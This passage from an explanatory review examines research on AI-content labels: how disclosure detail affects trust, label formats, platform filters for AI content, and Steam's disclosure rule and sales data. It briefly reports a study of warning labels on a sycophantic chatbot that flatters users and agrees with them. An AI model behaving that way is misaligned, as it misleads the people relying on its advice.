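Incorrect labels can also do damage. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, a mistaken AI label reduced the credibility of human-written headlines about as much as a correct label reduced that of ChatGPT's. A journalist whose own work is labeled by mistake therefore loses about as much credibility as one who used a chatbot.

Some readers no longer seem to treat missing labels as reassurance. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a genuine agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. People who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the photograph was genuine, and they rated the outlet lower by a similar amount. Part of this gap may exist because people who already distrust an outlet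 are quicker to suspect its pictures. Labels reduced the penalty modestly but did little to correct the mistaken beliefs.

In the comments experiment, too, participants who knew nothing about the source rated flawed comments about as harshly as those who thought AI had written them. This suspicion limits implied authenticity, but it also means honest human creators gain less from leaving their work unlabelled.

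### How long the effects last

Almost all of these experiments measured reactions within minutes. Wittenberg and colleagues inserted an unrelated task and found that the effect on belief survived this short distraction, but they could not measure it over days. They also note that earlier research on warnings suggests diminishing effects as people see more of them.

*A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, a newsletter article on behavioural design, reports that a 2026 longitudinal study found the influence of AI labels on sharing had dropped significantly after 18 days. The article does not name the study or give its size, and it wrongly describes the EU's optional icons as mandatory, so the figure deserves little weight for now.

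Even if the finding is correct, it could have two explanations. People may forget a label they once saw, so that the post gradually regains its credibility, or they may keep seeing labels and stop responding to them. Forgetting would mainly affect belief in particular false stories, and a more memorable explanation of what was false might help. Habituation would affect every label on a platform, and adding text probably wouldn't help because people would have learned to skip it.

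Reactions could also change as AI becomes more familiar. Altay and Gilardi ran their first experiment in the summer of 2023, when few people had used these tools at work. They expect the discount could shrink if readers see AI put to ordinary, supervised uses, or grow if they mostly meet it in false content. In the British study, a few sentences about AI in newsrooms removed much of the penalty, which supports the idea that it could shrink. The suspicion of genuine photographs supports the idea that it could grow.

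### Level of AI use and amount of detail

Most of the wording experiments varied the level of AI use that a label reported, not the amount of detail, so they aren't direct evidence for or against detailed labels. "AI-assisted", for example, is no more detailed than "AI-generated" but reports less AI use. Readers do react to the reported level, at least if they understand the terms, and they distinguish most clearly between work led by a person and work led by AI. This supports labels that show which of the two led the work. It is weaker support for a six-step scale of AI use, and little evidence for or against including a paragraph of production history.

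Adding a warning about harm seems to discourage sharing more than adding information about how the content was made. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found more detailed labels on AI images more transparent, but the added detail did not change their engagement.

The label on the flood writer's article should therefore say that she planned and checked it, because readers are otherwise likely to assume that the chatbot did everything. The label on her photorealistic picture of the street should say that the scene never happened, which naming the image generator would do little to convey.

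## Does more detail raise or lower trust?

A more detailed disclosure could raise trust by telling readers that a person planned and checked the work, which many of them won't assume from a bare tag. It could also lower trust by drawing attention to AI's part in the work or by sounding like an excuse. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust by admitting AI use, and they call this the "transparency dilemma". Extra detail could offer a way out of the dilemma or make it worse, depending on whether it reassures or alarms readers.

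Experiments have found that more detail can raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, partly because "detail" covers several kinds of information. Suppose the flood writer wants to expand the label "made with AI assistance". She could admit more AI use by saying that the chatbot wrote the first draft, credit human work by saying that she checked the facts herself, give a technical detail by naming the model, or warn readers that the picture shows a scene that never happened. All of these add detail, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on trust.

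### A news experiment with three levels of disclosure

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested how the amount of detail in AI labels affects trust in news. Forty people recruited around an academic institute each read 12 short articles, half about politics and half about lifestyle, in three sessions of four. The articles in each session were presented as coming from one invented outlet. ChatGPT had produced every article from a real news story, either by making small changes ("low AI") or by writing a new text based on it ("high AI").

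Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two, one group saw one-line disclosures at the top of the articles and the other group saw detailed ones. Each participant read low-AI articles in one of these sessions and high-AI articles in the other.

| | One-line disclosure | Detailed disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI | AI added "an extra layer to the editing process" | AI helped with "content structuring, language refinement, and fact-check suggestions"; a journalist reviewed, edited and approved everything; readers can report errors |
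| High AI | "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool" | AI drafted "substantial portions of the content", including story development and "factual synthesis"; human editors reviewed the final version; readers can report errors |

After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, for a total score of 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to see the article's source, and believed their tokens were limited. At the end of each session, they rated the outlet on the same scale and said whether they would subscribe to it. Prajod and colleagues excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure, which left 34.

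| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, all topics | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in the article, politics | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in the article, lifestyle | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in the outlet | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.459 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed disclosures worsen the transparency dilemma, while one-line disclosures largely avoid it. They suggest that news organisations could favour concise disclosures.

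The evidence that detailed disclosure lowers trust comes mostly from two rows of the table. Trust in lifestyle articles fell by about 0.8 points on a scale with a range of 12, and fewer people wanted to subscribe. Trust in political articles did not fall, and trust in the outlet was almost the same as with no disclosure.

The rise in source-checking is harder to interpret. Prajod and colleagues treated it as a sign of distrust because earlier research had linked it to lower trust. But in interviews, 22 participants said they had spent a token out of interest or curiosity, while 19 mentioned trust. Even if distrust caused the rise, a publisher that wants careful readers might welcome the extra checking.

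At the end, participants saw all the disclosures and chose the type they preferred. Twenty-two of the 34 chose the detailed version, 11 chose the one-line version, and one said it depended on how much AI the outlet had used. People who liked the detailed version said it showed which steps involved AI, and some valued the assurance of human approval and the contact for reporting errors. Its main drawback was length, and six people expected readers to skip it.

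Most participants preferred the kind of disclosure that seemed to make people less willing to subscribe. These findings are compatible, because a reader can value an outlet's candour and use the information to decide against paying for it. One participant said that if an outlet made most of its content with AI, "I can just get the news myself".

### What else changed with the longer text

The detailed disclosures also described more AI use. In the low-AI condition, the one-line text mentioned only editing, while the detailed text added structuring and fact-checking suggestions. Some readers may have reacted to AI's involvement in fact-checking rather than to the length of the notice. The detailed text also mentioned human review, which should have raised trust, so the experiment measured the combined effect of details that probably raised trust and others that probably lowered it.

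Fewer people wanted to subscribe when they read that AI had done more. With a one-line disclosure, 50% wanted to subscribe after the low-AI session and 38% after the high-AI session. With a detailed, paragraph-long disclosure, the figures were 33% and 22%. Changing from low to high AI use lowered the rate by about 12 points, and changing from one line to a paragraph lowered it by about 16. If the paragraph also made AI use seem greater, part of the 16-point drop was due to perceived AI use rather than detail.

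The order of the sessions is a second problem. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so any change over time looks like an effect of disclosure. For example, people who think their tokens are limited may save them early and spend them late, and eight participants said they had spent a token because it was the last article. People might also be less keen to subscribe to a second or third invented outlet than to the first. The comparison between one-line and paragraph-long disclosures avoids this problem, since both groups saw their disclosures in the same two sessions, but it is much weaker evidence of a loss. The percentages correspond to 14 of 32 subscription decisions by 16 people in the one-line group, and 10 of 36 decisions by 18 people in the detailed group.

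Prajod and colleagues report a z-score (a difference divided by its standard error) of 1.955 for the fall in subscriptions between no disclosure and detailed disclosure, and 2.133 for detailed disclosures on high-AI articles. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. Treating each decision as if a different person had made it gives exactly these scores, and a score of only about 1.4 for the difference between one-line and detailed disclosures. But the same 18 people made all 36 decisions in the detailed condition, and they had also made decisions in the first session. A test that followed each person across sessions could give a stronger or weaker result.

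Two of the p-values for trust in lifestyle articles do not fit their z-scores. A larger z-score should come with a smaller p-value, but the paper gives 0.023 for a score of 2.269 (no disclosure against detailed) and 0.040 for a score of 2.827 (one line against detailed). Exchanging them would make them consistent with most of the paper's other results, so somebody probably swapped them by accident. Both would still be below 0.05, so the fall in trust for lifestyle articles would remain statistically significant, although it is one of many comparisons among 34 people who all had some experience with AI tools.

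### Explicitness with AI use held roughly constant

Wang and Liang separated the effect of detail from that of AI use more cleanly. They analysed Kickstarter's records and ran four small experiments in which Americans read a project description with an AI disclosure. The experiment on detail compared a real disclosure with a ChatGPT-written version that differed in how explicit it was and in as little else as possible. Another experiment varied how much AI the creator had used.

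| Version of the disclosure | Willingness to pledge money (1 to 7) | Perceived competence of the creator (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Explicit | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Little AI involvement | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Heavy AI involvement | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Explicit detail raised willingness to pledge by 1.6 points, while heavier AI use lowered it by 2.7. Participants who read the explicit statement thought the creator more competent and were less likely to suspect "AI washing" (deceptive claims about AI). In Wang and Liang's analysis, perceived competence accounted for most of the gain. The explicitness experiment had only 67 participants after exclusions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

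The Kickstarter records are consistent with the experiment. Among projects that disclosed AI use, those whose statements were more explicit than the median raised roughly twice as much money as the others, after adjusting for other features. Creators who explain their AI use clearly may also run better campaigns in ways the adjustment missed. A typical project with an explicit disclosure still raised much less than one that disclosed no AI use.

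If both experiments are right, a longer disclosure can raise trust when it explains the same AI use better, and lower trust when it reveals more AI use. That would account for much of the conflict between them. Prajod and colleagues' result may be due more to what their paragraph disclosed than to its length.

Tone is another possible difference. In Wang and Liang's other two experiments, a personal and candid statement raised willingness to pledge from 2.7 to 4.3, while an overly enthusiastic one lowered it from 4.6 to 3.2. The detailed low-AI disclosure in the news experiment also linked AI use to the outlet's commitment to "transparency and responsible innovation in journalism", which some readers may have taken as public relations. Nobody has tested the effect of that sentence separately, but a publisher could easily leave it out.

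Other research suggests that the kind of detail matters. Toff and Simon, whose experiment Prajod and colleagues describe, found that people trusted articles less if they carried an AI label, but this effect was smaller when the articles' sources were listed. Li and Lu, cited by LeeYouk, compared explanations for using generated news images. People responded better when the organisation said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a plain disclaimer, but they still trusted it less than if it had used photographs.

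### Images on social media

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* varied the amount of detail in labels on AI-generated images, but not the amount of AI use. Nearly all of its 105 participants were undergraduates taking part for course credit. Each saw six AI images, three of low-stakes subjects such as animals and mountains and three of high-stakes subjects such as protests and police.

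The basic label said that the image came from generative AI tools. The moderate label added a description of the image and the name of the model, such as an astronaut cat and Stable Diffusion. The maximum label added that AI images are often made for art or entertainment and "may not accurately represent real-world events".

On a five-point scale, participants rated the maximum label 1.1 points more informative than the basic one, about 1.0 more helpful, 0.7 clearer and about 0.5 more trustworthy. But the labels made no significant difference to how believable or manipulated the images seemed, how much effort people thought had gone into them, or whether participants would like, share, comment on or look into the posts. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a shift of about a quarter of a point.

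The researchers suggest that platforms can use detailed labels without losing engagement, which is fair for images like these. But every AI image in the experiment had a label, so the results can't show whether labelling itself reduced engagement. Each participant also saw all three levels of detail and could easily compare them. The ratings might differ less if each person saw only one kind of label.

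The results may also have been flat because the added details gave participants little they could use. Every label disclosed that AI had made the image, and most people can see that a picture shows a cat in space without a caption. When asked what made a label trustworthy, 40% of participants emphasised technical details such as the tool or model, but 24% wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of the image, and 15% wanted to know its purpose, such as satire or education.

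*Labeling Synthetic Content* tested ten label designs and found that the design affected trust in the label but not engagement. The designs differed in tone, colour and position as well as detail, so the difference in trust can't be put down to detail alone. People engaged differently with political and entertainment posts, so a post's subject seems to have mattered more to engagement than its label did.

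### Chatbots, news posts and warnings

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, studied whether detail has different effects in conversation and in news. They recruited 60 students from a high school in Henan, China, and analysed valid questionnaires from 54. One group saw no labels, one saw simple labels and one saw detailed labels. Every group viewed six replies from AI accounts to social media users and six news posts with AI-generated images, while equipment tracked their eyes.

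For the replies, the simple label read "AI social bots". Students who hovered over the detailed version saw an extra sentence explaining that a large language model produced the automated replies. For the news images, the simple label read "Image is AI-generated". The detailed one added a statement that the AI had learned from many images and the instruction "Please carefully discern."

In the chat setting, students who saw the simple label trusted the AI account more than those who saw no label, and were more willing to interact with it. The detailed label had no significant effect on trust in the account or willingness to interact, compared with no label. Students who saw the detailed label trusted the platform less than those who saw the simple one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the technical information made students more cautious about the platform but hardly changed their attitude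 to the account.

News images had the opposite pattern. The simple label reduced trust in the post, and the detailed label made students less willing to share it. Half the posts carried true news and half carried false news, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that reactions depended on whether the news was true.

The extra sentence on the news images included a warning, so the effect on sharing may come from the warning rather than the detail. The sentence also had little information about the particular picture, because every image generator learns from many images. Students who read it learned nothing about who had made the image, what it was supposed to show or whether the event was real.

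The students looked at the news posts for an average of 2.5 seconds without a label, 2.8 seconds with a simple label and 2.3 seconds with a detailed one. They also looked at the simple label for longer than the detailed one, relative to its size. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a drawback of disclosing too much. However, a longer label takes up more space, so viewing time per unit of area can fall even if people read every word.

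The simple label seemed to improve trust in AI and knowledge of it more among light internet users, while the longer explanation seemed to work better for students who spent more time online. Perhaps light users wanted a plain answer and heavy users knew enough to use a technical one. But a typical group had fewer than 20 students and there were many statistical comparisons, so this result is more useful as a hypothesis than as a reason to show different labels to different people.

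A much larger experiment on chatbots found that explicit warnings slightly lowered trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels with 2,610 people who read or received advice from a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. The first label only disclosed that the chatbot was AI, the second also warned that it was sycophantic, and the third added a description of the possible impact on users.

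The basic label had no significant effect on how people saw the chatbot. The two warnings, which named specific faults, reduced people's moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 43rd. People also saw the chatbot as less objective and were less likely to say they would return. But the labels had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

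### The same information in different formats

A publisher also has to decide how to present the details. *More Human or More AI?* compared four formats that gave roughly the same information about how a journalist and ChatGPT had made a news article:

- **Text:** a short paragraph describing what the model and the journalist did.
- **Role-based timeline:** a row of person and robot icons, with a caption for each step.
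- **Task-based timeline:** five stages from story idea to publication, with details that appeared if the reader hovered over a stage.
- **Chatbot:** a menu of questions about the article, such as what the AI did.

Each of the 32 participants saw every format with four articles. Two were mostly human work that ChatGPT had lightly restyled, and ChatGPT had written the other two from a headline. In about two-thirds of cases, participants correctly judged whether the article was mostly human or mostly AI-made. In most other cases they thought it was an even blend, and only about one answer in 20 mistook a mostly human article for a mostly AI-made one or the reverse.

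The format still changed how people divided credit between humans and AI. For mostly human articles, the role-based timeline made AI's share seem larger than any other format did. Compared with the text, it almost quadrupled the odds of an answer closer to the AI end of the scale. It also made participants more likely to think AI had checked the facts. For mostly AI articles, the task-based timeline made the human share seem larger than the text or the chatbot did, but the confidence intervals for this shift include no effect.

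A likely explanation is that timelines give every step about the same space, whatever its importance. If AI only polished the style, a robot icon as large as the person beside it makes AI's contribution look substantial. If AI wrote the whole draft, a five-stage timeline still shows a journalist who had the idea, reviewed the text and published it. A timeline can therefore mislead readers about how much of the work AI did, even if every step shown is accurate.

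*More Human or More AI?* also found that no format was best at everything. Participants found the role-based timeline clearer than the text, and both timelines gave a better overview of the process. The text was the worst at conveying specific steps. The chatbot gave the most in-depth information but was the hardest to understand. People spent about 150 seconds on each chatbot trial, including the questionnaire, compared with 110 to 116 seconds for the other formats.

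The experiment did not measure trust in the articles, but it is still relevant because readers lose more trust when they think AI did more of the work. An outlet that used the role-based timeline for lightly edited journalism might lose more trust than one that gave the same facts in a paragraph. An outlet that publishes mostly AI-written articles could use the task-based timeline to make them look more human.

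### Why the experiments disagree

| Source | Design | Sample analysed | Outcome | Effect of more detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prajod and colleagues | No disclosure, one line or a paragraph on news | 34 adults | Trust in the article | Down for lifestyle, no clear change for politics |
| | | | Subscriptions | Down, but uncertain |
| | | | Source-checking | Up, but session order may explain it |
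| | | | Stated preference | 22 of 34 preferred detail |
| Wang and Liang | Vague or explicit disclosure for a crowdfunding project | 67 adults | Willingness to pledge | Up |
| *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* | Three levels of detail on AI images | 105, mostly students | Rating of the label | Up |
| | | | Believability and engagement | No significant change |
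| Chen and colleagues | No label, simple or detailed, on AI replies and news images | 54 school students | Trust in the platform (replies) | Down compared with the simple label |
| | | | Sharing (news images) | Down compared with no label |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Three increasingly explicit labels on a chatbot | 2,610 people | Trust in the chatbot | Slightly down |
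| | | | Influence of its advice | Little change |
| *Labeling Synthetic Content* | Ten label designs or no label | 911 people | Trust in the label | Varied by design; detail not isolated |
| | | | Engagement | No significant change |
| *More Human or More AI?* | Similar information in four formats | 32 people | Perceived human and AI shares | Shifted with the format |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies measure different things. People usually say they prefer more detailed labels, but more detail leaves their trust in the content unchanged or lowers it, except on Kickstarter, where it made people think better of the creator.

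In LeeYouk's study, fifteen viewers examined posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, some of which had detailed records of how the creator had used AI. In 26 of 135 evaluations, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. For an AI-generated picture of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.5 out of 5, while trust in the picture's authenticity averaged 1.7. One viewer explained, "If it's AI generated, I inherently trust it less".

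This is a reasonable reaction to a fabricated picture, and LeeYouk accepts that lower trust may be an appropriate result of disclosure. An earlier study by Feng and colleagues, cited in the research on image labels, found that information about an image's origin lowered trust especially for potentially deceptive media. A fall in trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a label has failed. Lower trust would be a good result for the flood writer's photorealistic picture but unfair to text she had carefully checked.

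It is not obvious which kind of fall occurred in the news experiment. The detailed disclosure on the high-AI articles included an assurance that human editors had reviewed them. But Prajod and colleagues had used ChatGPT's text without human edits, apart from deleting a paragraph where an article was too long, so readers who remained wary were arguably right.

The effect of detail on behaviour depends on what people are asked to do. Liking or sharing a post is quick and often has little to do with trust, and detail without a warning has not been shown to change it. Giving money is a more deliberate choice, and detail made people more willing to do it in some cases and less willing in others. A Kickstarter backer wants to know whether the creator can deliver, so a clear explanation is evidence of competence. A news subscriber is partly paying for journalists' work, and a list of tasks that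 AI did may suggest there is less of that work to pay for.

The medium matters because it affects what people want from a label. In a chat, they want to know whether they are talking to a person, so a technical sentence about language models adds little to a short label. In a news post, they want to know whether the event happened, and even a short label may make them doubt it.

The evidence on stakes is less consistent. In the news experiment, detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle stories but not in political ones. Some participants thought one line was enough for unimportant news such as fashion, so a paragraph about AI on a light story may have seemed excessive and made readers wonder why it was there. For political articles, a detailed disclosure made people check sources more often than no disclosure did. In the image experiment, participants found low-stakes images more believable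 and liked them more, but there was no sign that the effect of detail depended on the stakes.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers put the disclosure in front of participants. Prajod and colleagues told people to read it and excluded those who hadn't. A news site can't do either, and its readers would probably skip a paragraph of disclosure more often than a single line. Detail is therefore likely to affect trust less outside the laboratory, and mainly among readers who already care how an article was made.

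## How people filter, avoid and penalise tagged content

A filter can act on a label even if the reader never looks at it. The filter can only show or hide content, so whether the label has two levels or six, someone has to choose the level at which hiding starts.

### One line between show and hide

Suppose a feed contains 100 articles. People wrote 50 without AI, 30 are AI-assisted and 20 are AI-generated. Ana wants no AI in anything she reads, while Ben objects only to AI-generated articles. Both set their filters to hide as much unwanted material as the labels allow.

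| Labels on the feed | What Ana sees | What Ben sees |
|---|---|---|
| One tag for any AI use | 50 articles, all wanted | 50 articles; the filter hides 30 that he wants |
| One tag for AI-generated articles only | 80 articles, 30 of them unwanted | 80 articles, all wanted |
| "Assisted" and "generated" labels, all honest | 50 articles, all wanted | 80 articles, all wanted |
| The same two labels, but 10 of the 20 generated articles carry "assisted" | 50 articles, all wanted | 90 articles, 10 of them unwanted |

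Each binary tag sets the cutoff where only one of the two readers wants it. Adding a level to the labels lets Ana and Ben choose different cutoffs using the same labels.

The false declarations in the last row hurt only Ben, because Ana hides both labels anyway. Of the 40 articles now labelled "assisted", 10 are actually AI-generated. If Ben hid that group too, he would avoid those 10 but lose 30 articles he wants. This makes sense only if he dislikes an unwanted article more than three times as much as he likes a wanted one. If all 20 generated articles carried the "assisted" label, that threshold would fall to one and a half times, the same as under the tag for any AI use, and the third step would be useless to him.

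Filters also change what creators gain by declaring less AI use. Suppose 20% of readers filter like Ana, 20% filter like Ben and the rest don't filter. An unlabelled article can reach everyone, an "assisted" one 80% of readers and a "generated" one 60%. If a single tag covers any AI use and Ben keeps his filter on, every tagged article reaches only 60%. The "assisted" label therefore gives honest light users of AI a larger audience than the single tag would, but a heavy user can gain the same 20 percentage points by choosing it falsely, or 40 points by not labelling the article at all. Creators who admit to a little AI help lose readers like Ana completely, while readers who only think less of labelled work may still read it.

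Missing labels weaken all of these schemes. In Indicator's 2026 audit, Pinterest labelled 67% of the synthetic test posts it received and Instagram labelled 14%. If a platform labelled Ben's 20 unwanted articles at Pinterest's rate, about 8% of what he saw after filtering would still be AI-generated. At Instagram's rate, it would be about 18%, compared with 20% without a filter.

Wrong labels also do more damage when they are used to filter content than when they are only displayed. People who see a mistaken tag on a drawing can question it, but if a filter hides the drawing, probably only the artist will notice.

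### Controls on social platforms

Filters for AI content are fairly new. Gao and colleagues found that only four of the 40 platforms they reviewed in mid-2025 let users adjust how much AI content they saw: DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and Pixiv. TikTok has since begun testing such a control. Users of the social network Bluesky can filter out AI content by subscribing to an outside labelling service, according to Indicator.

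| Platform | Control | Signal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | "Display" or "Hide" in search results | Label for works in which AI did all or most of the production | Hides labelled works |
| Pinterest | A switch for each of several categories | File metadata and a detector | Shows fewer AI images |
| TikTok (test) | One setting, beside topics such as dance and sports | Creators' declarations, Content Credentials, watermarks and detectors | Shows more or less AI content |
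| Medium | "Show less" on an individual story | The reader's own judgement | Trains the recommendations |
| Bluesky | Subscription to an outside labeller | Whatever that service labels | Filters labelled posts |

Pixiv's threshold suits Ben because works with a modest AI contribution carry no label. Ana would still find these works in her results and could not identify them.

Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) describes a single "AI modified" label for images that AI generated or altered, with an appeals system for mistakes. In October 2025 the company added switches for AI images in beauty, art, fashion and home decor, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds*. A user can therefore filter out AI images of home decor but keep AI art. However, the home decor switch may also remove photos of real rooms retouched with AI, even if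 the user objects only to fully generated ones.

The switches reduce AI images but don't remove them all. Social Media Today notes that a screenshot of an AI image loses the original's metadata, so Pinterest may fail to recognise it. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Pinterest correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in Indicator's March 2026 audit, but its overall labelling rate was much lower.

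Some users told the Daily Dot that the switches did not work or did not appear, while others were delighted. In 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto moderation*, the artist Eva Toorenent says she removed most AI images from her board by rejecting them one by one, which took a lot of time. Another artist was fighting to get the "AI modified" label taken off her own work.

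TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) describes a setting that lets users adjust how often they see AI content but is not meant to remove it entirely. ChannelX (2026) still described the setting as a test in July 2026, although TikTok had by then labelled over 3 billion videos, up from 1.3 billion in November 2025. The setting treats AI as another topic, but people use AI to illustrate videos about history, celebrities and many other subjects. Users can't choose to see less AI in one subject and more in another, as they can with Pinterest's switches.

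Neither company seems to have published how many people use these controls or how much AI content they remove. The nearest evidence comes from an audit of TikTok's older controls. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on simulated phones and trained them to like a subject, starting with cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" on each one. The button is in the share menu or appears after a long press, so many people may not know about it.

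The reduction did not always last when Kaplan and colleagues later had some accounts resume watching the unwanted subject. Among accounts that had only skipped the videos, the subject returned in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five sports betting runs. Among accounts that had used "Not Interested", it returned in two of five runs each for cooking and fitness.

This suggests that TikTok's recommendations respond to explicit requests when its software can recognise what to avoid. An AI setting may be less effective because a synthetic video can look like an ordinary one. If a viewer turned AI content down but then watched an unlabelled fake to the end, thinking it was real, TikTok might also recommend more videos like it.

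Other platforms apply one cut-off to all users. Medium allows fully AI-generated articles but leaves them out of its recommendations, a cut-off similar to Ben's. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, prohibits using chatbots to draft or even revise a review, which is closer to Ana's. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, bans AI answers, and one of its reasons is that anyone who wanted one could have asked a chatbot. ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content* also lists Spotify and the video app diVine as platforms that filter for all users.

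Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, by contrast, wants AI content labelled but not filtered, and users will not be able to turn it off, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*. Labelled AI content can therefore still appear in the feeds of people who would rather see none.

### Steam's rule and its narrowing

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers on its games store, Steam, to disclose AI-generated content, and the game's store page shows what they wrote in a separate section. The presence of this section works like a binary tag, and its text serves as a short but detailed disclosure.

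Valve's original rule, as quoted in a 2024 discussion on the forum Hacker News, covered "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" made with the help of AI tools. Developers seem to have paid little attention to the part about code. One participant counted roughly 1,354 disclosures, including those for demos and add-ons. Only 24 mentioned code or Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and in about a third of those the developers denied using AI for code.

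In January 2026 Valve narrowed its AI disclosure rule for Steam. Zimmer (2026), in *Steam Quietly Changed Its Generative AI Disclosure Requirements for Developers*, reports that developers no longer have to disclose tools that merely speed up their work, but must still disclose AI-made game assets, AI-made marketing material and any AI that generates content while the game runs. The rule now refers to "content that ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to The Executive Brief's *120 of 338 new Steam games (June 9-14) listed AI content*. This brought the rule closer to what developers were already declaring. Because it now covers what players see and hear rather than how a studio works, players who object to AI code can no longer rely on a game's Steam page to identify it.

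The blogger fragwyz checked the store pages of all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 for *Three years of AI on Steam*. About 7% of new games disclosed AI use in February 2024, the first month when the new rule shows up clearly, and about one in three did by mid-2026. Over the whole period, monthly releases with a disclosure rose from about 13 to 530, while those without one rose from about 1,030 to 1,320. The Executive Brief gives a similar share for a week in June 2026, when 120 of 338 new games disclosed AI use.

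At that level the bare tag is a poor filter for anyone except Ana. Avoiding every game that has a disclosure now means skipping a third of new releases, from a game with a few AI paintings to one whose artwork, sound, story and translation all involved AI. People can often tell these cases apart by reading the disclosure text, which a filter based on the tag doesn't use.

### Sales of games that disclose AI

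Steam doesn't publish sales, so analysts usually count reviews instead. In *AI in Games*, a study for the market data company Game Oracle, Burton (2025) counted the first-month reviews of games released between January and October 2025, leaving out free-to-play titles. To decide which other factors to adjust for, he drew a causal graph, a diagram of what he thought influenced both a developer's use of AI and a game's reviews.

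The final sample had 9,879 games, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that the raw differences between games that disclosed AI use and those that didn't were small. After adjusting for publisher, developer experience and type of game, Burton estimated that developers who used AI received about 53% fewer reviews.

Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* reports that AI use made no difference among low-quality games, while established studios lost 40% to 60% of their sales. Game Oracle takes this as a sign that AI stigma punishes developers who would otherwise have succeeded. That is plausible, since well-known studios have fans to disappoint and journalists who will write about them. But weak games also have few sales to lose. About 28% of games in the census had no reviews at all, and a game that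 would sell almost nothing anyway can't show a penalty even if players dislike its label.

The fragwyz census also found a gap. Among games released in the same month, those with a disclosure were about 55% as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales. This ratio had not improved in two years. Unlike Burton, fragwyz did not adjust for the developer's experience or publisher, so some of the gap is probably due to beginners using AI more.

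Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz also found that 22% of the AI games in the census with significant revenue had added the disclosure after release, in one case 20 months after. Many did so around the time of the January 2026 rule change. These games count as AI games in the census, although their early buyers saw no disclosure. If successful games were more likely than unsuccessful ones to add a disclosure later, the 55% figure understates how badly games do when they disclose from the start.

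### What confounding leaves open

Neither analysis can show how much of the gap is a reaction to the label. Burton set out to estimate how many reviews a game would get if its developer used AI, compared with the same game made without it. Even a perfect estimate would combine several effects, because some players may see the disclosure and leave, while others may never notice it but dislike the art in the screenshots. Only the first group is responding to the label, so the design doesn't support calling the whole loss "stigma".

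Developers who use AI may also differ in ways the adjustment missed. If a small art budget halved a game's reviews, and 60% of disclosing games had one compared with 30% of the rest, disclosing games would get about 18% fewer reviews even if nobody reacted to the AI. Burton's 53% gap would then shrink to about 43%. Budgets would have to differ much more to explain the whole gap, so using AI probably still has some effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

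Game Oracle tried to measure this vulnerability. PC Gamer quotes its conclusion that, to explain away the penalty, a hidden factor would need to make the odds of AI use 2.7 times as high and cut reviews by 22%. These numbers are hard to interpret, because a factor that cuts reviews by 22% can't produce a gap of more than 22%, even if every disclosing game has it and no other game does. They may instead be the point at which the result would stop being statistically significant. If so, the result is less secure than it sounds, because a difference in budget could easily have effects that large.

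Burton also assumed that developers disclose honestly because Valve controls their main source of income. In PC Gamer's view, undisclosed AI use is common. If so, the comparison group also includes games that use AI, and the estimate mixes the penalty for using AI with the penalty for disclosing it.

The late disclosures could support a better test. If a game's weekly sales fell after it added the section, compared with similar games that added nothing, the label would be the likely cause, because the game itself had not changed. fragwyz dated the disclosures but did not report this comparison.

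The reception of well-known games made with AI has varied. *The Finals* used AI extensively and was hugely successful, and *Crimson Desert* sold millions of copies after using AI-generated placeholders. PC Gamer's impression of the new *Crazy Taxi*, however, was that people had talked more about its developer's use of AI than about anything in the game.

### The tag or the explanation beneath it

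Burton recorded only whether a game had a disclosure, because the texts were too messy to group without introducing bias. His 53% therefore averages games whose developers wrote one careless line with games whose developers explained themselves well.

fragwyz did compare the texts. One group consisted of the 138 AI games with at least 1,000 reviews. The other was a random 400 that had fewer than 50 reviews after at least nine months on sale.

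| Disclosure text | Successful games | Unsuccessful games |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 22 words | 13 words |
| A single line of ten words or fewer | 13% | 35% |
| Words that play down the AI's part, such as "assist" | 59% | 41% |
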